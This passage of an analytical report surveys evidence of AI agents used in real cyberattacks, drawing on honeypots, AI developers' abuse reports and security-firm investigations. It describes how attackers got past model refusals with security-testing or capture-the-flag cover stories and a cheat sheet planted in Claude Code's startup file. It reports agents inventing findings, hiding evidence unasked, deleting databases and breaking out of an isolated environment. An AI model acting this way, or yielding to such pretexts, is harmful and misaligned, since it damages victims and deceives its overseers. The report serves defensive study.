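| NebuSec, as reported by @IT | Company systems and code | From 15 November 2026 | – | 5 sessions |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Services that ask for a model's name | 2026 | – | At least 1 |

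Palisade's detections were doubtful, while decoys in 2026 captured the complete instructions of several agents and the names of others. The bait had also changed, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that agents had become much more common.

Better bait explains much of the difference. The operators who sent their instructions to Zenity Labs and Symantec were looking for a model to run an agent on, which an SSH server doesn't provide. Palisade's SSH decoys could have run throughout 2026 without recording any of these requests. If people were already hijacking models for this purpose in 2024, the decoys of that time would have missed them.

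A fair test of whether agent attacks are increasing would compare the same bait at different times. GreyNoise reported no agent instructions from its imitation Ollama servers in the winter of 2025–26, while Zenity Labs caught three operators in the spring. But these were separate networks, and one may have been more convincing. Three catches are also too few to rule out chance. Even if the two networks had been equally good and agents equally common in both periods, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of all three catches falling in the second period. Elzer and colleagues' decoys then ran through the summer and caught no such attack, while Symantec's caught one.

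Still, the number of agents has probably grown, because they are now easier to get. When Palisade tested its trap in 2024, it built its own hacking agents. In 2026 an operator can use Strix, HexStrike AI or ARTEX, and HexStrike AI comes packaged with Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers. The catches show that some people do use agents, including one who pointed an agent at a real company's website, but they don't show whether there are dozens of such people or many thousands.

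These results also give some support to the view that agents are rare. Operators who want a free model actively look for servers like Symantec's, so they should have had a fairly high chance of finding it. Yet among tens of thousands of addresses, Symantec described one attack agent. If hijacking models to run hacking agents had been common by the summer of 2026, a decoy like that should probably have received many sets of instructions.

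But the share of addresses makes such agents look rarer than they are. Before using a server, an operator has to find it and check that it works, and scripts can do both with little computing power. One operator could send thousands of scouting requests from hundreds of addresses, then run the agent from just one.

The newer decoys, like Palisade's, couldn't record agents that attack only chosen organisations. NebuSec's decoys came closest because they imitated internal company systems, but they were on NebuSec's own website.

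## What AI developers found in their own logs

An agent that attacks only a chosen list of companies may never touch a decoy. But if it runs on a commercial model, every step it takes goes through the developer's computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google search their logs for misuse, close the accounts of the attackers they find, and publish some of the cases. Their reports describe in detail how attackers use agents, but it's much harder to tell from them how many attackers do.

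### What provider logs record, and what they miss

The harness resends the conversation to the developer at every step, so the developer's records (provider logs) contain both the operator's instructions and the results of the agent's commands. If an agent breaks into a clinic's database and prints the names of the first 20 patients, the developer receives those names.

Attackers can also reveal secrets in what they send to a model. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

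But a developer receives only the requests that go to its own models. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* reports that an espionage group known as UNC6508, which attacked several US hospitals, installed a model directly on the computers it had compromised, where no commercial provider could monitor it. Malware that the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine sent its requests through Hugging Face to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, so Gemini's logs couldn't have contained them.

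Accounts also don't match attackers one to one. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that used software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so each company would see only part of the group's activity. Other attackers use somebody else's account, so the developer sees their traffic as a paying customer's. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that thieves broke into companies' cloud systems to use their AI access, in some cases running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

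Misuse is hardest to find when it looks legitimate. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses on a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition on practice machines, and Gemini helped. Google notes that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. A developer can therefore miss an attacker who lies convincingly, or close an honest user's account by mistake.

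Some malicious requests don't include a cover story that could be doubted. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes malware called HONESTCUE, which sends Gemini a request for ordinary-looking code and uses that code to download more malware. Google thinks anyone who saw only the request would be unlikely to call it malicious.

Provider logs also tend to end before the harm is done. They contain the agent's claims and what its tools returned, but not what the operator later did with the stolen data. Investigators can sometimes fill this gap by matching the logs with events elsewhere. In one case in Google's February report, an attacker used Gemini to look for specific people's email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of those accounts.

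### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 gave the first detailed account of an agent used in a criminal operation. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code is a ready-made harness that lets the model run commands on the user's computer, normally to write and test software. The criminal gave it a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing, and had it scan thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones.

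Once inside a network, the agent collected credentials and helped choose which files to copy. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them, which is the usual ransomware method. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

This was an agent-run attack, because the operator kept directing the agent. The case also shows why provider logs are useful. An investigator at one of the 17 organisations would have found stolen passwords and an alarming note, much as after any other extortion. The conversations with Claude revealed that the victims were linked and that a model had helped set the amount demanded.

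### How the espionage campaign worked

Anthropic noticed a more automated operation in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to a later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the group set up its agent by running Claude Code on Kali Linux and connecting open-source hacking tools as MCP servers, so that Claude could use them directly.

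The operators first chose the targets. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company testing a client's defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Claude then mapped the targets' systems, often several targets at once, and searched for weak points. When it found a promising flaw, it wrote and tested an exploit. After breaking in, it collected credentials and tried them on other machines in the network. It also searched databases and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. It kept written notes throughout, so the operators could stop and resume the work or hand over access to others.

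Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made four to six important decisions in each attack. A person approved the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials on further machines, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target and preparing an exploit, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

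The agent also often overstated what it had found, and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is also a problem for anyone reading the logs, because an agent may report that it has broken into a company when it hasn't.

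Models still had this weakness a year later. In October 2026, after two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Google attributes them to language models, according to Help Net Security, and security researchers had to check each one.

### The dispute over the November report

Many security researchers were unconvinced by the November report. Their most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses and the fingerprints of their files, which other companies can look for in their own records. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report contained bold claims without verifiable evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, took the lack of indicators as a sign that Anthropic didn't want anyone to check its account.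 He also expected existing defences to work, because the attackers had relied on open-source tools.

Other critics doubted how much the agent had done. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to cooperate 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with refusals and nonsense. Michał Woźniak, another security specialist, told The Guardian that Anthropic was describing fancy automation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence.

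The complaint about indicators is fair, because they would have let other people confirm the intrusions. But they wouldn't have shown that Claude carried them out, since an internet address and a list of open-source tools look the same whether a person or an agent is using them. Only the conversations with Claude could show which it was, so a better check would be for an outside investigator to read a sample of the logs.

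The 80–90% figure is hard to assess because it depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's example, the agent worked for at least an hour and the operator for at most ten minutes, so the agent's share of the working time was at least 86%. But the operators made all the decisions to attack, to spread and to steal. A high percentage also isn't enough to answer Woźniak's objection, because an ordinary scanning program makes nearly all the network requests once a person starts it. Claude's choosing what to do next after reading each result is a better answer, since a scanner doesn't do that.

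Tentler's doubt is now harder to maintain. Claude was unreliable during the campaign, which suggests that the attackers did have to put up with some nonsense. The contest story that got past Gemini's refusals was much the same trick as GTG-1002's story about security testing. In later laboratory tests, agents built on many different models also attacked decoys when researchers told them to.

Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that it presents as powerful and useful for defence. Its first announcement also mistakenly described thousands of requests per second, which it soon corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. On the other hand, it was admitting that a foreign intelligence operation had fooled its model and run on its servers for a while, which reflects badly on a company that markets itself on safety.

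Guru and colleagues add that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but they work for Anthropic and used its records. The independent evidence since then is about similar attacks. In May 2026, Google described a suspected Chinese-linked attacker who used two agent tools, HexStrike AI and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of these tools kept a memory of the targets' systems and chose which program to run next. Such cases make Anthropic's account more believable, but they don't confirm the 30 targets or the 80–90%.

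### OpenAI's reports and the question of new capabilities

OpenAI's threat reports from February, June and October 2025 are much less alarming. By October, the company had disrupted and described more than 40 networks since it began such reporting in early 2024, including propaganda campaigns and scams as well as hackers. It concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up their old methods and weren't getting new offensive capabilities from its models.

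Most of the hacking cases OpenAI found were AI-assisted. Criminals and state groups used ChatGPT to research tools, fix bugs in malware and write phishing emails. When the model refused an openly malicious request, some asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and put them together themselves.

A case from June also shows why counting accounts is difficult. The Russian-speaking developer of malware that OpenAI named ScopeCreep signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. A count of closed accounts would include the developer many times, and an investigator who looked at only one account would see an ordinary programming question.

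OpenAI's conclusion and Anthropic's report, which came out five weeks later, concern different questions, so they don't conflict even though they may seem to. GTG-1002 used well-known tools and kinds of break-in, so its agent had no new capabilities, but the agent did most of the work. An agent with no abilities beyond a skilled person's still matters if it does the work of several such people overnight.

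Different people may also have misused the two companies' products. Attackers who wanted an agent may have preferred Claude Code in 2025, or OpenAI may have had some of these attackers and not caught them. We can't tell which from either company's reports.

### Google's series, from productivity to agents

Google has published such reports since January 2025, so readers can follow one group of researchers over almost two years. Besides Gemini's logs, the researchers can also draw on evidence from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. The table gives each report's main finding and the source of its evidence.

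| Published | Main finding about attackers' use of AI | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | More productivity, no new capabilities | Gemini's logs |
| November 2025 | First malware to query a model in live operations | The malware |
| February 2026 | Growing interest in agents, no breakthrough | Gemini's logs, matched with attacks |
| May 2026 | First exploit for an unknown flaw that was probably developed with AI | The exploit's code |
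| September 2026 | A mass theft of credentials by agents in under six hours | Mandiant's investigation |
| November 2026 | First system to find and exploit flaws without a person | An attacker's exposed server |

The most striking findings in Google's reports came mostly from outside Gemini's logs. If Google had published only what users asked Gemini to do, attackers would have looked considerably less advanced.

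Some of the earlier findings also had little to do with agents. The first malware in the table, APT28's PROMPTSTEAL (Google's name for it), sent Qwen two fixed requests, one for commands that collect information about the computer and one for commands that copy documents. It then ran whatever commands came back. It didn't send the results to the model for a second decision, so it was closer to a script that looks up its commands elsewhere than to an agent.

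PROMPTSPY, an Android program in the May report, is much closer to an agent. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of everything on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with the next place to tap. The program taps there and can then send a description of the new screen. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in Google's app store.

The exploit from May is an example of evidence from code alone. It let someone with a password get past the second login step of a popular administration tool, and criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. Google didn't believe Gemini had produced it, but had high confidence that some model had helped. The code was full of textbook explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This was probably an AI-assisted attack in preparation. The developer of whichever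 model it was might have had the whole conversation in its logs.

By February 2026, three months after Anthropic's espionage report, Google had found an underground advertisement for a tool that supposedly created autonomous agents, but no evidence of anyone using such capabilities in real attacks. Each company was describing what it had seen, so both could easily have been right, and Google's finding is only weak evidence that agents were rare.

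### The six-hour theft and the missing pipelines

Google published another report on 8 September 2026, and news coverage soon led with its Mandiant case. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions and prepared playbooks to build a team of agents there.

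The agents searched other organisations' systems for credentials and collected thousands. They managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up, and switched internet addresses without an operator. Planning, building and carrying out the campaign took less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. The traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, so a honeypot that received it might have recorded what looked like a scan from a legitimate company.

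DCNews's description of the system as completely autonomous may be fair for the harvesting stage. But the attacker had already broken into the cloud systems and written or obtained the playbooks, so "agent-run" describes the whole operation better, unless the attacker did nothing after the first instruction.

Help Net Security quotes the same report as saying that Google had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". This could easily mislead people into thinking that no attacker had run any kind of attack without a person. CyberInsider gives a narrower version, in which Google hadn't seen attackers use AI to discover zero-days (flaws for which no fix exists yet) and exploit them from end to end.

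The broad reading probably goes too far. In the rest of the quoted sentence, Google adds that attackers could be moving towards "this use case", which suggests that it meant one particular use. That use seems to be fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", because Google's next report, in November, announced the first system to do this. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* also contrasts that system with the partly automated scanning and exploitation in the September report.

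CyberInsider's version may be slightly too narrow, though. The system from November attacked flaws that already had a fix, so if the September sentence had been only about zero-days, this system wouldn't have been the case Google said it hadn't seen. Google most likely meant that it hadn't seen an attacker's system find and exploit a flaw without human help, whether or not a patch existed. That doesn't show that a person made decisions during every attack before September. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July don't contradict even the broad reading, because they belonged to OpenAI's tests and Google was writing about malicious attackers.

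Ten weeks later, Google announced the next report under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The claim is based on exploit_agent, a system that was on an attacker's publicly accessible server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to work out what the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit that may work on websites that haven't installed the update.

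The server also contained data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google hasn't explicitly linked the stolen data to any exploit that the system wrote, and hasn't said how many victims there were. So there is good evidence that somebody built such a system to attack real websites, but less evidence of how well it worked. Google sells a defence against such attacks and advertises it in the announcement.

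The phrase "for the first time" also needs care. Google found exploit_agent because the operator had left a server open. If five other, more careful operators had built similar systems in the spring, Google might not know about any of them, so the ten weeks between the two reports are a poor guide to how fast attackers moved.

In 2026 Google's researchers saw several groups, including criminals and suspected Chinese spies, use ready-made agent tools such as ARTEX. In October the company published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), with advice for organisations facing such attacks. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors, Help Net Security reports. Google finds that these tools favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces. That makes them easier to catch, so attacks that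 use them may make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, whereas most threat reports describe a few chosen cases. They summarized what each account had done, identified the techniques in each summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

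The accounts most commonly used Claude to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine per cent used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and many asked for help hiding their code from security software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it with remote-login services such as SSH.

This fits the low count on Palisade's decoys. If attackers mostly use models to write malware on their own computers, very few of them will send an agent to log in to an SSH server. The match isn't proof, because the banned accounts used only Claude and the decoys caught agents of unknown origin. But the two kinds of evidence conflict much less than the headlines suggest.

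In the study, 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, but that doesn't mean 80% of the attackers had an agent run their attacks. A criminal who has Claude Code write a password stealer and then sends it out by hand has carried out an AI-assisted attack rather than an agent-run one. The 54 accounts with lateral movement are a better starting point for counting agent-run attacks, though even they may include people who asked for advice and typed the commands themselves.

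Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the attacker was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, attackers asked less often for help with malware and phishing, and more often for help finding user accounts inside a network and copying data out automatically.

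The change may well be real, but the study can't show how much of it is. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also chose these 832 accounts from a larger set of banned ones because they had enough detail to classify. That would probably exclude someone who asked two questions about phishing, but not someone who spent a month inside a company's network. The number of risky accounts could also have fallen while their share rose, if Anthropic banned fewer accounts in total.

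GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The median for all 832 accounts was 16. GTG-1002 was unusual because its agent connected the techniques and decided when to use each one, and MITRE ATT&CK has no category for that. A company that records incidents only in ATT&CK's categories could therefore record an agent-run attack as an ordinary one. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to change this.

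### Why the logs give no rate

The developers' reports establish that attackers use agents against real organisations, and they describe how. They also set a minimum. By the end of 2025, at least two groups had used Claude in agent-run attacks, on roughly 47 organisations between them if no organisation was on both lists. No number of quiet honeypots can bring that below two. But the reports can't set a maximum, because the number of published cases depends on much more than the number of attackers:

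Published cases = (number of agent operators) × (share who use the developer's models) × (share of those it catches) × (share of those it publishes)

An AI developer could publish three cases whether 1,000 operators use agents in attacks or 50,000 do. Suppose that it publishes reports on 2% of the operators it catches. With 1,000 operators, it would publish three cases if 30% used its models and it caught half of those. With 50,000, it would also publish three if 10% used its models and it caught 3% of those. These figures are made up, but nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and the companies don't know how many attackers they miss.

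The choice of cases makes this worse, because developers tend to publish attacks that are new, large, or the work of a foreign government. A hundred failed attempts by teenagers may get only a line in a table. Anthropic's September 2026 finding that every class of attacker now worked with agents has a similar limit. A single example is enough to include a class, so the finding doesn't show how many attackers in each class use agents.

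Even complete logs would not be enough to calculate what share of attacks involve agents, because that also requires the number of attacks without them, which AI developers never see. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". His assumption may be sensible, but it covers a spy who uses a chatbot to translate an email as well as one who runs an agent.

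Developers could still publish something more useful than a series of cases by reporting each month how many separate operators they caught running an agent inside somebody else's network, using the same definition and detector every time. They could also have testers imitate attackers on their models and report how many of the testers they caught. Each company's figures would cover only its own models and miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight one, but they would show a trend that doesn't depend on which cases the company chooses to publish.

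## What security firms found at victims and on attackers' servers

Security firms usually start with a victim's machines or with files that an attacker left unprotected. Unlike AI developers, they can therefore also study attacks that used an open-weight model or models from several companies. Their reports are the most detailed evidence on individual attacks, but the firms, like the developers, tend to report striking cases.

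### An agent that opened its operator's files to the internet

In July 2026, Unit 42 described an attacker who ran DeepSeek in the Hermes Agent harness. The attacker tried to break into more than 460 systems, partly by hand and partly with the agent. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Unit 42's researchers believe this person worked independently of any state.

The best record of the agent's work is the log of a session on 7 May. Unit 42 recovered only one instruction from the operator, given at the start, though others may be missing. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit and used FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 84 Langflow servers. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the exploit. The agent noted that there were few such servers and that probably none were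 exploitable, and decided to look for a flaw with more potential victims.

The agent then looked up how many servers ran each of ten kinds of software, and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for recent exploits, sorted by how many users had starred them. It picked n8n, a program for automating office tasks, because an exploit for it had 258 stars and the underlying flaw had the highest possible severity score. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the version on roughly 40 of them, and found three vulnerable servers. One of the three had the type of web form the exploit needs, but the form required a login. The agent scanned the rest of its sample without finding an open form, and the recovered session ends there.

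An attacker who chooses targets like this will rarely meet a honeypot. If the sample was random, the agent would have had about a 4% chance of picking at least one of ten decoy n8n servers in China. It never looked for SSH servers in this session, so it would not have picked any SSH decoys.

All the confirmed break-ins came from the attacker's manual work. The attacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use for remote access, and ran commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a tool for running Python code in a browser. The agent would have got into the servers it tried if their settings had been weaker, so Unit 42 argues that it failed by a narrow margin. But finding a server with weak settings is a large part of a hacker's job, and the agent hadn't managed it. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual analysis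 in a few minutes, which seems high for a search of about 100 servers.

After the attacker sent a command over Telegram, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder instead of a separate one, which let anyone on the internet read the access keys, target lists and session logs. The attacker had been careful in other ways, such as emptying exploit folders after use, so Unit 42 might never have seen these files without the agent's mistake.

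### One prompt for every five commands

A much more successful attack took place between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, when someone used Claude Code to help break into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, investigated the attack, publishing a blog post on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the federal tax authority, the electoral institute and Monterrey's water utility among the victims, and says Gambit's researchers don't suspect a foreign government.

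The evidence came from servers the attacker rented. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI executed across 34 sessions. Claude wrote exploits, mapped the agencies' networks and gained higher privileges. The attacker sent the stolen server data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis and used the results to give Claude new tasks.

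Claude refused at first. The attacker then pasted a long cheat sheet on security testing into a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session, and didn't have to persuade it again. In later sessions, Claude took some steps without being asked, such as copying a file of encrypted passwords and hiding evidence of its activity.

An agent ran this attack, but the attacker prompted it often, on average once for every five commands and 32 times per session. Some prompts may have been just "continue", so the count doesn't exactly measure the attacker's decisions. Still, the attacker seems to have worked alongside the agent for weeks and been far more involved than someone who approves a summary every few hours.

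The amount stolen is less certain. SC Media reports that the tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Gambit counts 195 million taxpayer records, more than Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so the total presumably includes companies, dead people or duplicates. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, cites a report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. That supports the claim that somebody used Claude for these attacks, but it doesn't settle how many records the attacker took.

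### Large attacks in which AI only helped

During the same weeks, another attacker got into far more organisations without an agent. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker tried common passwords on login pages that the owners had left open to the internet.

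Amazon's researchers found step-by-step plans, scripts and victims' data that an attacker had left on an open server. From these files, they learned that at least two commercial AI models had written the plans and scripts. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further in. But a person ran the tools, and when a plan failed, that person couldn't fix it and moved on to an easier victim.

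This attack was AI-assisted, so its 600 firewalls count toward the total for attacks involving AI but not toward the number of agents.

Check Point Research describes a similar case, Bissa Scanner, which has run since September 2025 and has more than 900 confirmed victims. An ordinary scanning program broke into the websites. Claude Code helped the operator understand and repair the program and decide which victims were most valuable. Researchers found this operation on an exposed server too.

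Cisco's research group Talos found a case that is harder to classify. CyberInsider reports that in early 2026, Talos investigators saw a hacked machine contact a download server whose folders anyone could open. The server belonged to a Chinese-speaking criminal group that steals data and manipulates search results for money, which Talos calls UAT-10147. The server held a list of about 170,000 target web addresses, though the number of victims may be much smaller.

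In the Talos newsletter *Is cyber missing the marque*, Baccio writes that the group uses agentic AI to produce attack plans, automate exploits and develop malware, including a backdoor that can blind security software. ReversingLabs reports that Talos contrasts this with the usual help with scripts, while CyberInsider calls the same tools AI-assisted. Writing plans and malware is assistance, but Baccio adds that the AI solves problems and checks routes of attack as it goes, which would make at least part of the operation agent-run. We can't tell from the word "agentic" how often a person chose the next step.

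### Two governments in July 2026

The Israeli security firm Dream found a better candidate for an autonomous attack in an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), someone attacked Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July 2026. The attacker combined Hermes Agent with OpenClaw, another free harness, so that up to eight agents could work at once. Starting from one government website, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, guessed the passwords of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned a nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies.

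CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* uses Dream's own term, "near-autonomous", while SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* calls the attack "fully autonomous". Tenable quotes Kevin Surace, the head of a security company, who prefers "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets, set the goals, built the system and persuaded the model that the attack was an authorised test.

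All of those things can happen before an attack starts, so the attack was autonomous unless a person stepped in later, for example to review each wave and start the next. Either way, the attack got further than Unit 42's agent did with the same harness.

Reports also conflict on whether Taiwan has confirmed the attack. Tenable reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed it on 13 August, while TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that the ministry refused to comment. Dream is the only firm that has published an analysis of the archive.

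A second operation that month targeted Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, and the researcher Bob Diachenko found nearly 600 files in three open folders on a server in Hong Kong. Security Affairs' *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* reports that the operator already had access to several of the ministry's systems and had set up Hermes to run commands without asking for approval. The investigators don't know how the operator first got in, so a person may have started the attack before the agent was involved.

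### What Sysdig recorded on attacked machines

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes the first intrusion by an AI agent that the cloud security company Sysdig captured. Sysdig recorded the commands as they arrived on 10 May 2026. The attacker got into a Marimo server through the same flaw that Unit 42's attacker used, copied two cloud credentials, and used them to fetch an SSH key. With that key, the attacker opened eight short sessions on a server inside the network and copied out a database, all in 113 seconds.

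Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the published timeline covers 69 minutes. Forty-eight of those passed between the end of the Marimo session and the first use of the stolen credentials. A person may have transferred the credentials from one tool to another in that gap. Clark attributes only the stages after the break-in to an agent, so "agent-run" is the safest description.

Sysdig recorded another attack through the same flaw on 29 May. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes how the agent broke out of the isolated environment where Marimo was running and reached the credentials for the system that manages a company's other programs.

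The third case, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, is the most destructive. In *JADEPUFFER*, published on 1 July, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. The agent entered through a Langflow server, searched it for passwords and keys, and then attacked a company's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and began deleting whole databases.

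The agent printed the encryption key once and never saved it to a file. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying, though the harness may have kept the key in its log of the program's output. According to a code comment, the agent had already backed up the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

Sysdig couldn't see what the operator did. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, so the operator may have supplied the password and picked the victim. Even then, the agent could have carried out the attack autonomously.

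The Langflow server was probably a decoy. Clark doesn't say so, but mentions that one of the agent's files ended up "inside the jail", and that the agent read "planted" text and acted on it in sessions weeks apart. If so, a honeypot caught an agent during a real extortion attempt, using much the same test Palisade used on SSH servers. The difference is that attackers value Langflow servers for the AI and cloud keys they often hold.

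### How cases reach the public

Most of these cases became public through the attackers' own files:

| Case | When | Role of AI | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bissa Scanner | From September 2025 | AI-assisted | Attacker's exposed server |
| Mexican agencies | December 2025 to February 2026 | Agent-run | Attacker's servers |
| FortiGate firewalls | January to February 2026 | AI-assisted | Attacker's open server |
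| UAT-10147 | Found in early 2026 | AI-assisted or agent-run | A hacked machine, then an open folder |
| Unit 42's attacker | May 2026 (recovered session) | Autonomous attempts failed, manual ones succeeded | Files that the agent exposed |
| Sysdig's two Marimo cases | May 2026 | Agent-run after the break-in in the first, described as fully automated in the second | Recorded commands |
| JADEPUFFER | Published July 2026 | Agent-run or autonomous | Recorded commands |
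| Taiwan | July 2026 | Agent-run or autonomous | Online archive |
| Thailand | July 2026 | At least partly agent-run | Open folders |

Check Point Research also noted that researchers had learned of every operation in its digest through attackers' mistakes or AI developers' monitoring, not through the victims' own defences. Sysdig's cases show that recordings from an attacked machine can be enough to reveal an agent, but only if somebody keeps full records of the commands and looks for an agent in them.

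Five of the operations discovered through attackers' files involved agents, if UAT-10147 counts. If one agent operator in 20 leaves files open and researchers find half of those, five cases would imply about 200 operators. If one in three leaves files open and researchers find them all, five cases would imply about 15. As with the developers' published cases, nobody knows the real rates.

Agent users could also make up a much larger share of attackers with open servers than of all attackers, because an agent can expose the attacker who uses it. Unit 42's attacker would probably have stayed hidden without the agent, and attackers who use ordinary scripts don't take that risk.

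The definition of a case varies. Tenable counted seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including one in which a developer's model broke out of its test environment with no attacker involved.

In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype from a university laboratory (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so it doesn't belong on a list of AI agents caught in real attacks. Researchers who find malicious code can work out what it would do, but they can't tell from the code alone whether anyone has attacked a victim with it.

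### Which signs point to an agent

Gambit and Unit 42 had session logs, so they could read what the agent did. A researcher who has only the commands that reached a victim must infer from them whether an agent was involved, and some of the usual signs are much more reliable than others.

Speed is strong evidence of an AI agent only when the attacker also adapts. In the JADEPUFFER attack, the agent created an administrator account and failed to log in to it at 19:34:36. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a 15-line program that deleted the account, prepared the password in a different way and created the account again, and this time the login worked. A script could respond that fast only if its author had foreseen the failure, and a person could hardly work out the cause in 31 seconds. One such correction might be luck or a well-prepared script, but Sysdig recorded several among more than 600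 separate payloads.

Clark's argument that the pace of the May attack points to an AI agent is weaker in places. Clark gives the rate of commands as both "sub-second cadence" and about one every ten seconds, and the published times fit the slower rate. The commands came from six internet addresses, but the attacker's relay service switched addresses automatically and would have done so for a person too. Stronger evidence is that the attacker opened a file containing the database password and used the password in a new command 13 seconds later.

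The commands in that attack also produced output that was easy for a program to read. The attacker put a line of dashes between results and cut long output to 30 or 40 lines, which suits a model that can take in a limited amount of text at once. Clark accepts that a careful person could write any one of these commands, and relies on the combination as evidence of an AI agent.

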